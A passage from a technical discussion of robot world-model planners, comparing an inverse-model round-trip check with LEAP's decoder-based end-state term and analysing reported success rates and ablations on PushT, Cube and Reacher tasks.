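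Standing still also gives a low residual, because an accurate inverse model infers no movement from an unchanging scene. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues found a related problem in robot models that predict both actions and future images (*Is the Future Compatible?*, 2026). They compared predicted outcomes with real ones. Successful attempts usually matched their predictions better, but on some tasks the failed attempts matched better, because the robot had stalled and a static scene is easy to predict. The distance to the goal normally keeps a planner from standing still, but a large β would weaken this effect.

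Tian and colleagues tested the check only with CEM and MPPI, so it remains unknown how well it works for gradient planners. A gradient planner can reduce the residual as intended, by changing the planned actions until their sum matches the inferred sum. It can also change the predicted states until the inferred sum matches the planned one, which amounts to an adversarial attack on the inverse model.

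Treating the inferred sum as a constant during backpropagation would remove the second gradient. But the planner could still reach an error in the inverse model while lowering the predicted cost, as CEM seems to have done in the 60-iteration searches on Wall.

### Checking the final state a second way

LEAP, the gradient planner that Pham and Bera propose in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, checks only the predicted end of a plan, using quantities such as an object's position that a decoder estimates from LeWM's features. The planner minimises

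C + 10E

where E is the average squared difference between the decoded quantities and their values at the goal, over the last two predicted states. The goal therefore has to come with these numbers, not only an image.

The decoder and the round-trip check address different failures. If two block poses have similar features, a plan can have a low C and still end in the wrong pose, and E may reveal the difference. But if the model wrongly predicts that an action moves the block to the goal, both C and E are low because both are computed from that prediction. The round-trip check might expose this error because it compares the actions with the predicted transitions.

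Pham and Bera illustrate the problem with a PushT search. CEM reached a lower predicted cost than an expert's actions (4.40 against 4.75), while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's. The plan moved away from the demonstration, but that doesn't mean it failed, since a different plan can also work.

Pham and Bera's ablation helps separate the decoder's contribution from the other changes. On 50 problems for each of four tasks, CEM had an average success rate of 77.0%. The gradient planner averaged 91.0% with C alone and 96.5% with the decoder term added. Most of the improvement over CEM therefore came from other parts of the planner, such as its learned starting plan and its optimizer. The decoder added the equivalent of 11 more solved problems out of 200. That gain may be optimistic, because Pham and Bera chose the decoder term's weight of 10 using the same kind of 50-problem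 tests. With a weight of 1 or 3, success on Reacher fell to 68%, compared with 86% without the decoder.

LEAP solved 100% of Cube problems in the final tests, compared with 81% for CEM with the round-trip check and replanning. The two results aren't directly comparable, because CEM has no learned starting plan.

In the same ablation, doubling LEAP's optimizer iterations from 10 to 20 lowered average success from 96.5% to 91.0%, mostly because Reacher fell from 92% to 78%. The longer search may have exploited the world model or the decoder, but some of the drop is probably chance, since each task had 50 problems and the settings were chosen from the same sweep.
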